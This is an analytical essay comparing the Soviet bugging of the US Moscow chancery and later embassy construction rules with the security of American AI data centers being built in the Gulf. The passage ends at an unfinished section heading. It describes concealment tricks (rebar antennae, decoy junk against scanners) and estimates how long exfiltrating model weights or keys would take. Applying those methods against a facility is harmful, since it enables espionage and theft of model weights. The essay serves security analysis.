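# US embassy construction in high-threat countries as a precedent for AI data centers abroad

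## Why the construction site matters, for embassies and for AI data centers

A government that builds an embassy builds on land another state controls, and the nearest labor, concrete and electricity come from the host country. In the 1980s the United States found that Soviet builders had planted listening devices throughout its new embassy office building in Moscow. It later used American workers and controlled materials to rebuild part of that building and to build its embassy in Beijing. US rules now specify who may work on a sensitive building abroad and what goods may enter the site.

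American companies are now building another kind of sensitive facility abroad, the frontier AI data center. It is a large hall, or a campus of them, full of specialized chips that train or run the most capable AI models. Some of the biggest planned outside the United States are in the Persian Gulf, where state-linked companies do much of the building. The embassy program is a natural precedent because its engineers had to produce a trustworthy building with workers they could not all trust. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sorts the risks of foreign sites into theft and sabotage, foreign jurisdiction, dependence on the host, and physical attack, and does not list building crews as a separate risk. Applying embassy construction rules to data centers is reasoning by analogy, and the analogy needs to be checked task by task.

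### What a builder can do that a later visitor cannot

The danger is an implant, a hidden device or alteration placed in a building or machine to collect or leak information. The familiar kind is a microphone wired to a small transmitter, but an implant can also be an extra component on a circuit board or a cable that runs somewhere the drawings do not show.

Planting a microphone is much easier on a building site than in a finished, guarded office. In the office, a spy has to get the device past the guards, open a wall, close it again and match the paint, all while the room is empty. The device then runs on a battery or on whatever wiring the spy managed to reach. On a building site, the walls are already open, and a person carrying a drill and a coil of wire attracts no notice. Hundreds of people from many subcontractors may come and go for years, along with truckloads of material from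 factories that nobody on the site has seen. The device can draw power from the building's own circuits, and it can even be hidden inside a precast beam before the beam arrives. Ordinary finish work, such as closing up and painting the walls, then covers any trace of the device.

Guards who start work on opening day can control what enters the building from then on, but an implant installed during construction is already inside. It then has to be found by a technical surveillance inspection, a specialist search of the building that US rules call TSCM. This is difficult because a builder needs only one good hiding place, while the searchers have to check every wall, floor and column. A radio receiver cannot detect a device that its owner has switched off remotely, and X-raying thick reinforced concrete is slow. Even a team that finds several devices cannot know whether it has found them all.

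After construction, an owner can still reduce what an implant collects by putting a shielded room inside the suspect building, encrypting what passes over its wires, or doing the sensitive work elsewhere. None of these measures establishes that the building is free of implants. The builders also know details such as where the cables run and which panel feeds the guard post, and searching the building can't undo that.

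US practice therefore starts guarding the site before it holds anything secret. The chancery is an embassy's main office building, where staff do classified work. They may handle classified information only in its controlled access area, which is closed to people without a security clearance. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building approved for the most closely held US intelligence. A construction security plan is the approved document that sets who may work on a secure site, with what materials and under what supervision. Cleared workers are people the US government has vetted and approved for access to secrets, at Secret or Top Secret level. Cleared American guards control entry to the site and search people and goods. Construction surveillance technicians, who are Top Secret-cleared Americans trained to detect implants, watch any uncleared builders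 at work.

### What each building protects

An embassy protects documents, codes, and what diplomats and intelligence officers say to one another in rooms they believe are private. The codes are the keys used to encrypt messages between the embassy and its capital, and a spy who has them can read those messages without entering the building again. Equipment can also leak secrets through compromising emanations, which are unintended electrical, radio or acoustic signals that reveal what it is processing. The US program to protect against these leaks is called TEMPEST. Most of an embassy's secrets are small amounts of information, and one overheard sentence about a negotiating position can justify an entire spying operation.

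For a frontier data center, Brookings lists specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights as the valuable assets. For the purpose of thinking about construction it helps to divide them a little differently:

- Model weights are the numbers a trained AI model consists of, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief with enough chips can run it without the developer's consent and can train away its safeguards.
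- Keys include the cryptographic keys that unlock stored weights and the credentials that let an administrator into the machines. They matter even where the operator uses confidential computing, meaning processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and prove to a remote party which software is running.
- Training methods are the code, settings, data choices and written lessons that went into a model. They let a rival build the next one as well as copy the last.
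- Chips are worth stealing for themselves. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal.
- Uninterrupted operation depends on power and cooling. Damage to transformers, generators or cooling systems can take a large cluster offline.

Brookings also counts covert access as a form of compromise, because an intruder could use it to watch or manipulate an AI system. Manipulation has only a loose counterpart in an embassy, where bugs are usually meant for listening. Someone who can write to a data center's machines might alter a model that customers continue to trust.

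The two buildings also differ in where the secrets are. In a chancery, people discuss them in meeting rooms, where a microphone can pick them up, while in a data center they are mostly on the machines. A microphone might still pick up something useful in the control room or the offices, but the data hall is noisy and few people talk there. An implant in the hall has to reach the machines through a network port, a power or cooling controller, or emanations from the equipment. An intelligence service would probably be more interested in the cable trays and control cabinets than in the plaster.

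### How long a hidden transmitter would need

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and the developer stores each at 16 bits. The arithmetic is short:

10^12 parameters × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10^13 bits = 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

A transmitter suitable for speech sends about 16,000 bits a second. At that rate, sending 1.6 × 10^13 bits takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Over a link of 1 megabit a second, the same transfer takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The speech transmitter can send a 256-bit key in 0.016 seconds.

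The table also includes two other small secrets and a fast link of the kind a data center uses for normal operations. All the times assume that the transmitter runs continuously and no data is lost.

| What leaves the building | Size in bits | At 16 kilobits a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 0.016 seconds | 0.0003 seconds | Under a microsecond |
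| One megabyte of notes on training methods, about a long novel's worth of text | 8 million | 8 minutes | 8 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| One hour of speech, recorded at 16 kilobits a second | 58 million | 1 hour | 58 seconds | 6 milliseconds |
| The weights of the trillion-parameter model | 16 trillion | 32 years | 185 days | 27 minutes |

A thief can shorten the slower transfers. If a version of the model stored at 4 bits per parameter is good enough, they take a quarter as long, or 8 years by the speech transmitter and 46 days by the megabit link. A hundred speech transmitters working in parallel would move the full weights in about 116 days, but searchers would then have a hundred signals to find. All these times assume that the implant can read the weights, which a microphone in a wall cannot do.

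A classic bug therefore threatens small secrets, such as keys, passwords, conversations and written methods. It could also give a spy initial access to the network, which other tools could then exploit. Stealing weights in bulk requires a fast route out, such as the building's own fiber connection or a storage drive. At 10 gigabits a second, the fiber connection could carry out 2 terabytes in 27 minutes, which is fast enough to worry any operator who does not monitor outgoing traffic. A drive that holds the same amount fits in a pocket.

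An attacker can combine the slow and fast routes. Suppose the operator encrypts its stored weights, and an insider or a hacker copies the encrypted file. The copy is useless without the key, but the key is only 256 bits long, so even a small, weak transmitter can send it. A limit on outgoing data therefore protects the weights only as long as someone also protects the key.

### What US companies are building abroad

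Most of the world's largest AI data centers are still in the United States. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large sites in operation or under construction worldwide (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). The largest sites planned abroad with American partners are in the Gulf.

The biggest is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, planned at 5 gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The project's leader is G42, an AI firm that the UAE's national security adviser controls, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The campus's American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. The plan for later phases changed after Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in March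 2026, and they will probably be spread across several sites. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported this December that the first two buildings, for 200 megawatts, were complete. They are now being tested before normal use while the builder, a G42 company called Khazna, mobilizes for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

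G42 builds the campus and operates it with US companies. The two governments reserved the computing capacity for large US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers when they announced the project (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Microsoft has separately committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the UAE, according to Latitude Media.

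In Saudi Arabia the central company is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Its plans are large and its current steps are modest:

- With the developer DataVolt, Humain has begun the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).
- An expanded deal with Nvidia adds 84 megawatts, of which 50 are for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name.
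- Amazon's cloud division has confirmed 50 megawatts of AI capacity for Humain by 2028, as Rijo (2026), in *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*, reported.
- Google has a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Elon Musk's company xAI has announced a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom. Both were still under construction in spring 2026, by Latitude Media's account.

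Plans outside the Gulf have shifted. OpenAI paused its British project in April 2026, and by September George Osborne, its head of relations with countries, was praising Canada's energy and land (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*).

Announced gigawatts are a poor guide to how many chips have been delivered. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized enough Nvidia processors to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each of the two Gulf countries, but only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). On July 14, 2026, a US rule lifted the export restrictions for the UAE. G42 can now buy far more chips and host frontier models, without the security conditions that Commerce had attached to earlier shipments. Any building security at the campus will have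 to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or the developers' own caution.

It is unclear whether anyone will train a frontier model at these sites. The stated purpose of the Abu Dhabi campus is to serve users from a location near almost half the world's population, and even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications over new models. A technical reason for this pattern is that inference, the process of answering users' queries, is faster from nearby machines, while training can be done almost anywhere. Brookings considers sites that develop models the most exposed, and it counts inference done for research as part of model development.

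A data center that only runs models for users is still a serious target. Chips need a model's weights in memory to answer a query, so a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would hold a copy of every model it offers. It wouldn't need the training code, the training data or unreleased models. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer in late 2024 that weights would be significantly harder to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, another researcher Transformer interviewed, said one reason is that the United States has less intelligence capability there to investigate and prevent theft.

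None of this is evidence that anyone has tampered with the Abu Dhabi buildings, and the UAE, unlike the Soviet Union, is a US partner. But a company controlled by the host's national security adviser is building the campus, and a project of this size will bring in many people whom neither government has chosen. The campus is also being built in phases, so once the first two buildings are running, crews will be pouring concrete and pulling cable next to halls that already hold working models. Many outsiders will therefore be on site, with walls still open, while there are models there to steal.

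## How the Soviet Union bugged the new US chancery in Moscow

US rules for guarding embassy construction sites came largely from what happened at the new chancery in Moscow. The United States signed a contract with a Soviet construction firm in June 1979 and laid the cornerstone that September. Tests later convinced American officials that the Soviet workers were building a listening system into the structure itself, and on August 17, 1985, the officials locked the workers out without warning.

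The chancery was 65 percent complete on that day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). But the State Department had spent only $23 million of a $65 million budget, or about 35 percent, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987). Both percentages can be right, because the walls, floors and roof were up but most of the mechanical, electrical and interior work remained.

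### A Soviet frame with American rooms inside

Under agreements of 1969, 1972 and 1977, the Soviet side built the chancery's structure from its own materials, and Americans were to finish the inside of the upper floors. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report to Congress on the Structural Assessment of the New U.S. Embassy* (1987) describes the frame. Two American firms designed the building's form and appearance, but the Soviet contractor did the detailed structural design, using a system common in Moscow. Soviet factories made the concrete columns, floor planks and wall panels, and crews on site fastened them together.

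Most of the columns were 40 centimeters square and one story tall. Workers joined them by welding together the steel reinforcing bars that stuck out of their ends and filling the gap with grout and concrete. The frame of the eight-story building was up by June 1982, and the outer walls were nearly finished by November 1983. The facing brick was the only structural material that did not come from Soviet factories.

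Americans on site could watch the welding and grouting, but they could not see inside the concrete columns, which arrived solid. No American had supervised the factory that cast them. Anything the factory had put inside was already behind several inches of concrete, next to the columns' normal steel reinforcing bars.

US officials expected the Soviet Union to try to bug the new chancery. One called an attempt "a foregone conclusion," according to *Accelerating Transformation*, a chapter of the U.S. State Department's official security history. During a 1953 renovation of the old embassy, Soviet builders had kept Americans off the site and hung tarpaulins over the structure. For the new chancery, the department sent more than 30 Seabees (Navy construction sailors), at least two security engineers, and nine or ten Marines. It also used fences, alarms, closed-circuit television, infrared viewers,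 and fiber-optic probes for looking into cavities.

The Seabees were also to build the most restricted areas, such as the communications vault. Arthur Hartman, the US ambassador in Moscow from 1981 to 1987, recalled in an interview for ADST, an association that collects diplomats' oral histories, that people generally felt they would be protected if American workers built the sensitive rooms. He said it did not occur to them that those rooms might be compromised anyway.

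### What the builders hid

The strongest public source confirming that the Soviets bugged the chancery is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which reported that inspectors had detected "a truly massive Soviet program" to embed surveillance devices throughout the structure. But the committee kept the details classified and published no diagram, device count or list of locations. Public knowledge of the method comes from other sources, which vary in reliability.

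The best of these accounts, the U.S. State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* (2011), reports that US officials found reinforcing bars in the concrete pillars altered to serve as antennae. They also found unauthorized changes to the roof design and caught construction workers putting objects into the concrete. The department's historian described these discoveries as the foundations of an extensive bugging network. "Foundations" seems the right word, because no diplomats had moved in and no public evidence shows that the system ever transmitted a conversation from the new chancery.

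Concrete columns need steel reinforcing bars, so detecting steel in one does not reveal a bug. An antenna is a conductor of a suitable length, and a modified bar can serve as one while still looking like part of the column. The welded joints also meant that steel ran continuously from the foundation to the roof. A press article from the time, *KGB Eavesdropping Pervasive, Persistent*, reported a suspicion that the builders had connected the building's steel into one huge antenna that could broadcast what hidden devices picked up. Neither the Senate committee nor the State Department's historian confirmed this, so it is best treated as a theory.

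Air & Space Forces Magazine adds several details, which it credits in general terms to congressional reports and State Department histories:

- Some devices sat where workers had welded steel I-beams together. A weld is an irregular lump of metal, so an extra piece of metal attracts little notice.
- Inspectors found a power source buried in a wall. It was shaped like a bow tie, and they called it the "batwing."
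- The concrete also held loose diodes, wrenches, pipes and other junk, which workers had thrown in to defeat scanners and metal detectors.

The Senate committee published none of these details, so they are less certain than the altered bars. They do make technical sense, especially the junk. One common type of scanner sends radio energy into a wall and detects the distinctive echo from electronic components, even when they are switched off. A diode connected to nothing returns the same kind of echo as a working bug, and a wrench can similarly set off a metal detector. Each decoy takes the builder little effort, but the searcher must open the concrete or guess whether it hides a real bug.

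Some of the suspicious objects were probably rubbish. In his ADST interview, Hartman tells of investigators picking out a couple of finds that turned out to be old cigarette packages. The National Bureau of Standards found incompletely filled column joints, gaps around interior walls and defective vault walls on the eighth floor. Its engineers judged the structural defects modest and fixable, but they did not assess security. A searcher who finds an unexpected hole in a joint still has to work out whether it was left deliberately or through poor workmanship.

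How the parts were meant to work together is still unclear. Hartman heard one theory that the Soviets would beam microwaves at the building, make the whole structure resonate, and recover conversations from the resonance. The United States had already encountered a simpler device activated from outside. In *Introduction to "Embassy Moscow"*, Representative Henry Hyde (1990) described a carved Great Seal of the United States, a Soviet gift that hung for years in the ambassador's residence. In 1952 a technician found a pencil-sized device inside it that worked only when someone outside directed a beam at it. Ordinary detection equipment had not revealed it.

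American engineers at the new chancery also noticed lights going on in the steeple of a nearby church and named it the "Church of Holy Telemetry," according to the U.S. State Department. The lights are suggestive but do not establish where a receiver was. A congressman's joke that the chancery was an eight-story microphone plugged into the Politburo has some truth in it, but people have repeated it as though it were an engineering finding. In 1999, Hartman still doubted that US intelligence knew exactly how the system was supposed to work, even though the KGB's chief had handed over what he called the plans in 1991.

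### How the Soviet Union guarded its own site in Washington

While Soviet workers built the American chancery, American workers were building a Soviet embassy on Mount Alto, a hill in Washington. The Soviet Union therefore faced the same problem, but it handled construction very differently. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two sites.

| Task | Soviet site in Washington | US site in Moscow |
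|---|---|---|
| Blueprints | Changed without warning during bidding; generally labeled rooms only as "office area" | Named virtually every office, which showed the builders where the sensitive areas would be |
| Concrete | Only concrete poured on site | Parts cast off site by Soviet factories, with no US supervision |
| Inspection | Checked all materials on site before use; often stopped work over questions | Less exacting checks; managers put the pace of construction first |
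| Supervisors | About 30 for an average of 100 American workers a day | 20 to 30 Seabees for 600 to 800 Soviet workers |
| Badges and schedules | Strict badge checks and a detailed daily work plan | No effective system |
| Cameras and perimeter | Tight perimeter; several video cameras inside and outside the buildings | Sensors and closed-circuit television that various "mishaps" soon disabled |

The differences in concrete and blueprints reinforced each other. Concrete poured on site starts as an open mold with a cage of steel inside, and a supervisor can examine both before the pour. Workers may still drop devices into the wet mix, as they did in Moscow, but they have to do it in front of whoever is watching. With a precast part, the supervisor on site can't inspect the mold or the steel before the pour. And if the factory's staff know from the blueprints which rooms will be sensitive, they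 can save their best devices for the columns around those rooms.

The closest data center equivalent of a precast column is probably a factory-assembled power or cooling unit that is shipped closed. This comparison is an inference from the Moscow case, not a published proposal. Such a unit already has electricity and often a network connection, so an implant inside it would have less need for a buried battery or an antenna made from reinforcing steel.

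The staffing gap was wider than it looks in the table. Each Soviet supervisor in Washington watched three or four workers, while each Seabee in Moscow watched 20 to 40. To match the Soviet ratio, the United States would have needed 180 to 240 people. The US contract also limited the State Department to nine on-site supervisors, according to Hyde, and sometimes only five were present. The limit presumably did not cover the Seabees, since the Senate committee reported at least 20 of them on the site.

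In April 1987 Robert Lamb, the State Department official in charge of diplomatic security, admitted to a House subcommittee that the American supervisors had lacked security clearances until late 1986, according to The Press' *U.S. knew embassy was being bugged* (1987), a New Zealand newspaper report. The US contractor had also employed a Soviet émigré as a design engineer. He returned to the Soviet Union shortly after the project ended, and investigators never established whether he worked for the KGB.

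Supervision was so loose that Soviet bricklayers, possibly as a prank, set darker bricks in the façade that from a distance read "CCCP," the Russian initials of the Soviet Union. The bricks were imported, but buying foreign material had not given the Americans control over what local workers did with it.

The United States also tried to bug Mount Alto, which put the Soviet precautions to the test. Hartman told ADST that American agents put small microphones in various bricks around the building, and that the Soviets later displayed them at a press conference. He believed the Soviets had found every one, but an ambassador's memory is weak evidence for that, and no intelligence service would have announced any that the Soviets missed. Still, Soviet inspectors clearly caught devices of the kind that American planners had in mind. The Americans in Moscow were also looking for microphones in bricks,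 but the Soviets used a different method there.

By 1985 the Soviet Union, despite its strict security, had finished the structural shells of the last three buildings at its Washington embassy, while the American chancery in Moscow was far behind schedule. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987), an audit for Congress, attributes part of the delay to the Soviet contractor, which lacked skilled craftsmen, could not supply materials on time and did not follow the schedule. American managers had given up careful inspection to protect that schedule, but the contractor missed it anyway. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviets had a smaller crew to watch and probably a better builder, but stopping work over a doubtful delivery evidently did not make their project the slower one.

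### Warnings from 1979 to 1985

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dated clear signs of technical penetration to 1979, soon after work began, and Lamb told the House subcommittee the same. "The supervisory people knew the embassy was being bugged," he testified, according to The Press. The construction staff had passed along information about the bugs as the bugs arrived.

In 1980 the government got something much more specific. Victor Sheymov, a KGB officer who had defected, urged US officials to stop work about six months after construction of the foundation began. According to Hyde, Sheymov described a plan with three layers:

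1. The builders would embed devices in the precast concrete and the steel beams.
2. The KGB would tunnel to the foundation. From there the building's design would let it run listening and video devices up to the top floor whenever it chose, after the walls were in place.
3. Agents would add more devices in furniture and equipment as chances came up.

Each layer backed up the others. The second layer would have been especially hard for an inspector to detect, because a search on opening day cannot find a device installed a year later.

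Sheymov spoke publicly about this only in 1990, after US inspectors had examined the building, so hindsight may have influenced his account. He was also describing a plan, and while the altered bars and embedded objects fit its first layer, the official accounts do not establish that anyone dug the tunnel. But Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, treated Sheymov's credibility as settled and wrote that the government got its first independent confirmation in 1982.

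By then the United States could no longer stop cheaply. Stopping in 1980 would have meant abandoning only a foundation and perhaps a little more. The frame was complete in June 1982, and workers then added the outer walls.

The National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence and code security, also sent a team to Moscow in 1982. The team found a chancery "honeycombed with insecurities," according to a declassified agency history quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine includes the finding in its account of the new building, but the phrase may describe the old embassy, where diplomats were still working. The FBI also investigated and confirmed that the situation was serious, and the agencies briefed President Reagan. *Embassy Security* (Engelberg, 1987) reports that Reagan and his advisers watched a slide show about the Moscow embassy's vulnerability in 1984. The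 Senate committee did not hear its first testimony about the new building until 1985, and construction stopped that August.

### Why the work went on

US intelligence agencies believed they could neutralize any devices they found, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. That belief gave officials who knew about the bugs a reason to let construction continue, watch the Soviets install devices, and deal with them later. It also meant that a public dispute over the construction terms would have gained little. Lamb testified that the government had a strategy for finding the devices, but conceded that it fell short because the Soviets had used the structure itself for listening.

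That concession points to the plan's main weakness, which was that finding a device did not always make it removable. An inspector can cut a microphone out of a plaster wall in an afternoon, but not a device that is part of a column holding up six floors. The inspector may be able to jam or shield it, but only with a good idea of how it works, which the Americans did not have.

The agencies' confidence also rested on a one-sided record. In 1960 the US ambassador to the United Nations announced that Americans had recovered more than 100 devices from their missions and residences in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. That count leaves out every bug the searchers missed, so it doesn't show how good they were at finding them. Hyde argued that the carved seal should have been warning enough, since it had hung on the wall for years before a technician found the device.

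James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary and CIA director, reviewed the building for the government in 1987. He concluded that the United States could no longer assume it would be able to detect and neutralize Soviet devices. He told the Senate Budget Committee that the Soviets had been far enough behind in past years for Americans to do so, but that they had since closed the gap and in some areas had been ahead. His review found that the United States did "not yet understand either the technology or the underlying strategy" of the system in the chancery.

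Schlesinger mostly blamed the United States for allowing the Soviet Union to cast columns and beams off site. He wrote that the bugging was "both foreseeable and foreseen" and that the State Department had been among the last to appreciate the extent of Soviet espionage. He recommended replacing only the top floors, and the government eventually carried out a similar partial rebuild of the chancery.

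According to Hyde, some people blamed the State Department, saying it had ignored intelligence warnings because it wanted its new offices and feared a diplomatic fight. State's defenders blamed the intelligence agencies for trusting their own searches too much. Hyde thought both were probably true. Hartman told ADST that when he arrived, nobody was coordinating the builders with the intelligence staff, and that the builders hardly cared what the Soviets might install. A committee took up the problem only after he had talked to the FBI and the CIA in Washington.

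### Hartman's case that the danger was overblown

Hartman was also the best-known opponent of the security campaign. In 1984 he sent Washington a harshly worded classified cable against proposed changes. He objected most to efforts to cut the Soviet presence in the United States to the size of the American one in Moscow, which he thought would amount to a virtual break in relations. In 1985 he lobbied members of Congress in person, telling them that the embassy could operate securely despite electronic bugging and that other alleged weaknesses were exaggerated. He even said that eavesdropping helped him by giving him another channel to the Soviet leadership. Some other diplomats also thought the White House security staff worried too much about bugs.

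This was less eccentric than it sounds, because American diplomats in Moscow had assumed for decades that the KGB was listening. Former secretary of state George Shultz recalled that on his first visit, in 1973, officials told him that one shielded, boxlike room in the embassy was the only secure place in the city for a private talk. If staff discuss secrets only in such a room, bugs elsewhere in the building do limited harm. Hartman also argued that it was safer to employ Russians whom everyone knew to be KGB informers than to bring in American support staff whom the KGB might recruit. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the Moscow embassy before moving to the one in Vienna, confessed to helping the KGB. His case supported Hartman's warning that Americans could be recruited, but it also made the embassy's general security look much worse than Hartman had claimed.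 A review led by another former defense secretary, Melvin Laird, faulted Hartman for failing to correct the security problems.

Most of what Hartman said in those years concerned the old embassy and its Soviet employees. He did not deny that the Soviets had bugged the new chancery, and in his 1999 interview he traced the problem to the off-site casting, much as Schlesinger had. His argument about how much harm the bugs could do depended on the staff having at least one room they could trust, but any such room in the new chancery would have stood on Soviet columns and floors. Witnesses before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in April 1987 showed little confidence that any measure could guarantee secure conversations there.

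## Agreeing terms with the host government

Almost seven years before the cornerstone of the Moscow chancery was laid, the United States agreed in writing to let Soviet factories make the building's columns and Soviet crews put them up. Better guards and searches might have caught more of the implants, but Soviet factories would still have cast the concrete.

### The Moscow bargain

On May 16, 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged embassy sites. The Soviets received 12 acres on Mount Alto in Washington and the Americans received 10 acres behind their existing embassy in Moscow, each on a free 85-year lease, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. The State Department had turned down a hilltop in Moscow because it was too far from the center. The Soviets accepted Mount Alto reluctantly, but it was an ideal place for eavesdropping equipment. Bobby Inman,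 a former deputy director of the CIA, told Time that the intelligence agencies knew this and that the State Department wouldn't listen.

The exchange also let the Soviets keep their old chancery in Washington after the new one opened, while the United States gave up the same right in Moscow. By 1986 the United States wanted that right back, and Hyde expected the Soviets to demand concessions in return.

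The two sides had given themselves 120 days to agree on how to build, but they took three and a half years. The Soviets proposed their usual terms for foreign embassies, under which a Soviet contractor controlled every phase of the work. In 1972 an American team offered to split the job. The host country would build the foundation and structure with its own materials. The embassy's owner would direct everything else and could get materials from anywhere, but it had to use host-country workers except on the interiors of the top four floors, where it could choose its own. Both governments signed the agreement on December 4, 1972.

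The negotiators divided the work by how sensitive the rooms were, so the Americans got the rooms where they would keep their secrets. The negotiators should have paid more attention to how hard each part of the building would be to search afterward, because the split left the concrete and steel to the Soviets and gave the Americans the plaster and paint. US intelligence agencies objected to Soviet-built walls, according to Time, but President Nixon was trying to ease tensions with Moscow and told the State Department to close the deal.

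Hyde reported three reasons that the department gave in internal documents for accepting Soviet labor and materials:

- American builders in Moscow would have entitled the Soviet Union to bring its own builders to Washington, where they might spy. This was a real cost, but the department gave it more weight than the risk of Soviet builders inside its own walls.
- Soviet workers might be cheaper, especially since Moscow promised full cooperation in supplying them. Moscow broke the promise, which helped push up the cost. The department had estimated the whole complex at $75 million to $100 million and had committed $142.9 million by 1987, according to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987).
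- The Soviets had built every other foreign embassy in Moscow. This was evidence of how firmly they held to their terms, but it was no evidence that the other embassies were free of bugs. Hyde thought the other Western governments had made the same mistake.

The two sides did not settle the details in a protocol until 1977. Stansfield Turner, President Carter's CIA director, wanted only US citizens to build the embassy and wanted them to take lie-detector tests when they came home. He told Time that Carter approved the idea but the State and Defense departments blocked it. Even with their support, the US would presumably have had to renegotiate the 1972 agreement, which gave the structural work to the Soviets.

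### How Washington lost its leverage

The 1972 agreement did give the United States some useful leverage, because it required the two countries to build and occupy their chanceries at the same time. State Department officers had stressed the need for parallel timetables. In March 1977, however, the department let the Soviets start building in Washington, more than two years before it had a construction contract in Moscow. When it signed one in 1979, the Soviet apartments on Mount Alto were essentially complete, and the department let Soviet diplomats move in. The occupancy rule did not prevent this because it covered only the chanceries.

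That 1979 contract also limited the State Department to nine on-site supervisors. Once the Soviets had their apartments, the Americans had much less to offer in exchange for more supervisors, or for anything else they needed when construction ran into trouble. Charles Perkins, who sat on a security advisory group for the project from 1976 to 1981, claimed that sophisticated protective measures had been available. According to Hyde, Perkins concluded that American officials had rejected most or all of them.

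The occupancy rule still gave the United States some leverage. After US officials found the bugs in 1985, they barred the Soviets from moving into their Washington compound, according to The Moscow Times. The ban presumably applied to the offices, since diplomats had been living in the apartments for years. But the United States also needed Soviet consent to rebuild its chancery. In December 1990, GAO reported that the work depended on a new construction agreement and that the target date for reaching one had passed. It estimated that schedule delays and higher inflation forecasts had added about $13 million to a $270 million project.

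Moving to another site would have required even more consent. Hyde (1990) told Congress in *Embassy Moscow* that officials first estimated that negotiating for new land and preparing it would add two or three years. Later guesses rose to five years or more, because power was shifting away from the central government, and city or even borough officials might now have to approve. Soviet officials also warned that the local utilities could not serve a second large building. The United States would have to pay for the upgrades and perhaps wait for them.

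On June 15, 1992, almost seven years after the lockout, Russia agreed to let Americans build the chancery with American materials and to an American-controlled design. It is hard to know how much the empty Soviet offices in Washington contributed. The Soviet Union collapsed during the talks, and that may have mattered more.

### What diplomatic law gives an embassy

An embassy starts with some rights that no one has to negotiate. They come from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a treaty that almost every state has joined. In the text published as the Centre for International Law's *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), these provisions matter most to a builder:

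- Host officials may not enter the premises without the consent of the head of mission, and may not search the building or its contents (Article 22). The host must also protect the premises against intrusion and damage.
- The host may not open or detain the diplomatic bag, a marked package or set of packages that may hold only diplomatic documents and articles for official use (Article 27). The text sets no size limit.
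- The host must admit other goods for official use free of customs duty, but under its own laws and regulations (Article 36). The article exempts a diplomat's personal baggage from most inspection and contains no such exemption for the embassy's goods.
- The sending country chooses its own staff (Article 7). The host may keep the mission to a size it considers reasonable and normal (Article 11), and may reject any individual without giving a reason (Article 9).

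The diplomatic bag therefore has much stronger protection than ordinary official cargo. Before 1961, a host that suspected a bag could challenge the courier, and the sending country then either took the bag back unopened or allowed an inspection that both governments supervised. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, explains that the treaty's negotiators debated this option at length but dropped it. Today, the host may not open a bag even if it suspects abuse.

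The convention is less helpful during construction. It gives no country a right to bring in a building crew. It defines the premises as buildings "used for the purposes of the mission," so a host could argue that an unoccupied building isn't covered. The rule against entering without consent did little for the United States in Moscow, because the Americans had consented to the Soviet crews. A country that wants to use its own builders, or to have ordinary cargo pass unopened, has to negotiate these terms with the host.

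### What reciprocity adds

Denza attributes much of the convention's success to reciprocity. Every state sends and receives diplomats, so its own people abroad are in a sense hostages for its good behavior. Article 47 allows a host to apply a rule restrictively to another country's embassy if that country applies the rule restrictively to the host's embassy. In the United States, the Foreign Missions Act of 1982 created an office in the State Department to manage such exchanges. The office can approve or deny a foreign mission's request to buy, renovate or sell property, according to *China's Foreign Missions in the United States* (Menon and Roberts, 2024).

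The large embassies that the United States and China built in each other's capitals in the 2000s are the best example of reciprocity helping a builder. The two projects were underway at the same time, and each country feared listening devices. Dawn's *US, China work on spy-proof embassies* (2006) reported that they agreed to let each other use their own workers. About 500 Americans built the key portions of the Beijing embassy, and a similar number of Chinese workers were in Washington. Both countries also imported materials and equipment for the sensitive parts.

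The agreement treated long-term workers as administrative and technical staff of the embassy. This filled the convention's gap on labor, because such staff are immune from arrest and criminal prosecution. The host could not simply jail a welder to pressure him. In return, the United States accepted several hundred foreign builders in its own capital, which the State Department had refused to do in 1972.

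Reciprocity can also escalate a dispute. When the United States closed China's Houston consulate in July 2020, alleging espionage, China closed the American consulate in Chengdu. Parallel construction also creates leverage only while both buildings are unfinished, but an embassy needs pumps, cable and door hardware for decades afterward. If a part travels as ordinary official cargo, customs officers may claim a right to open it, and the embassy must then decide whether to trust a part that someone else has handled. If the construction agreement ends on opening day, the treatment of later shipments depends on relations between the two countries at the time.

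### Where a data center starts

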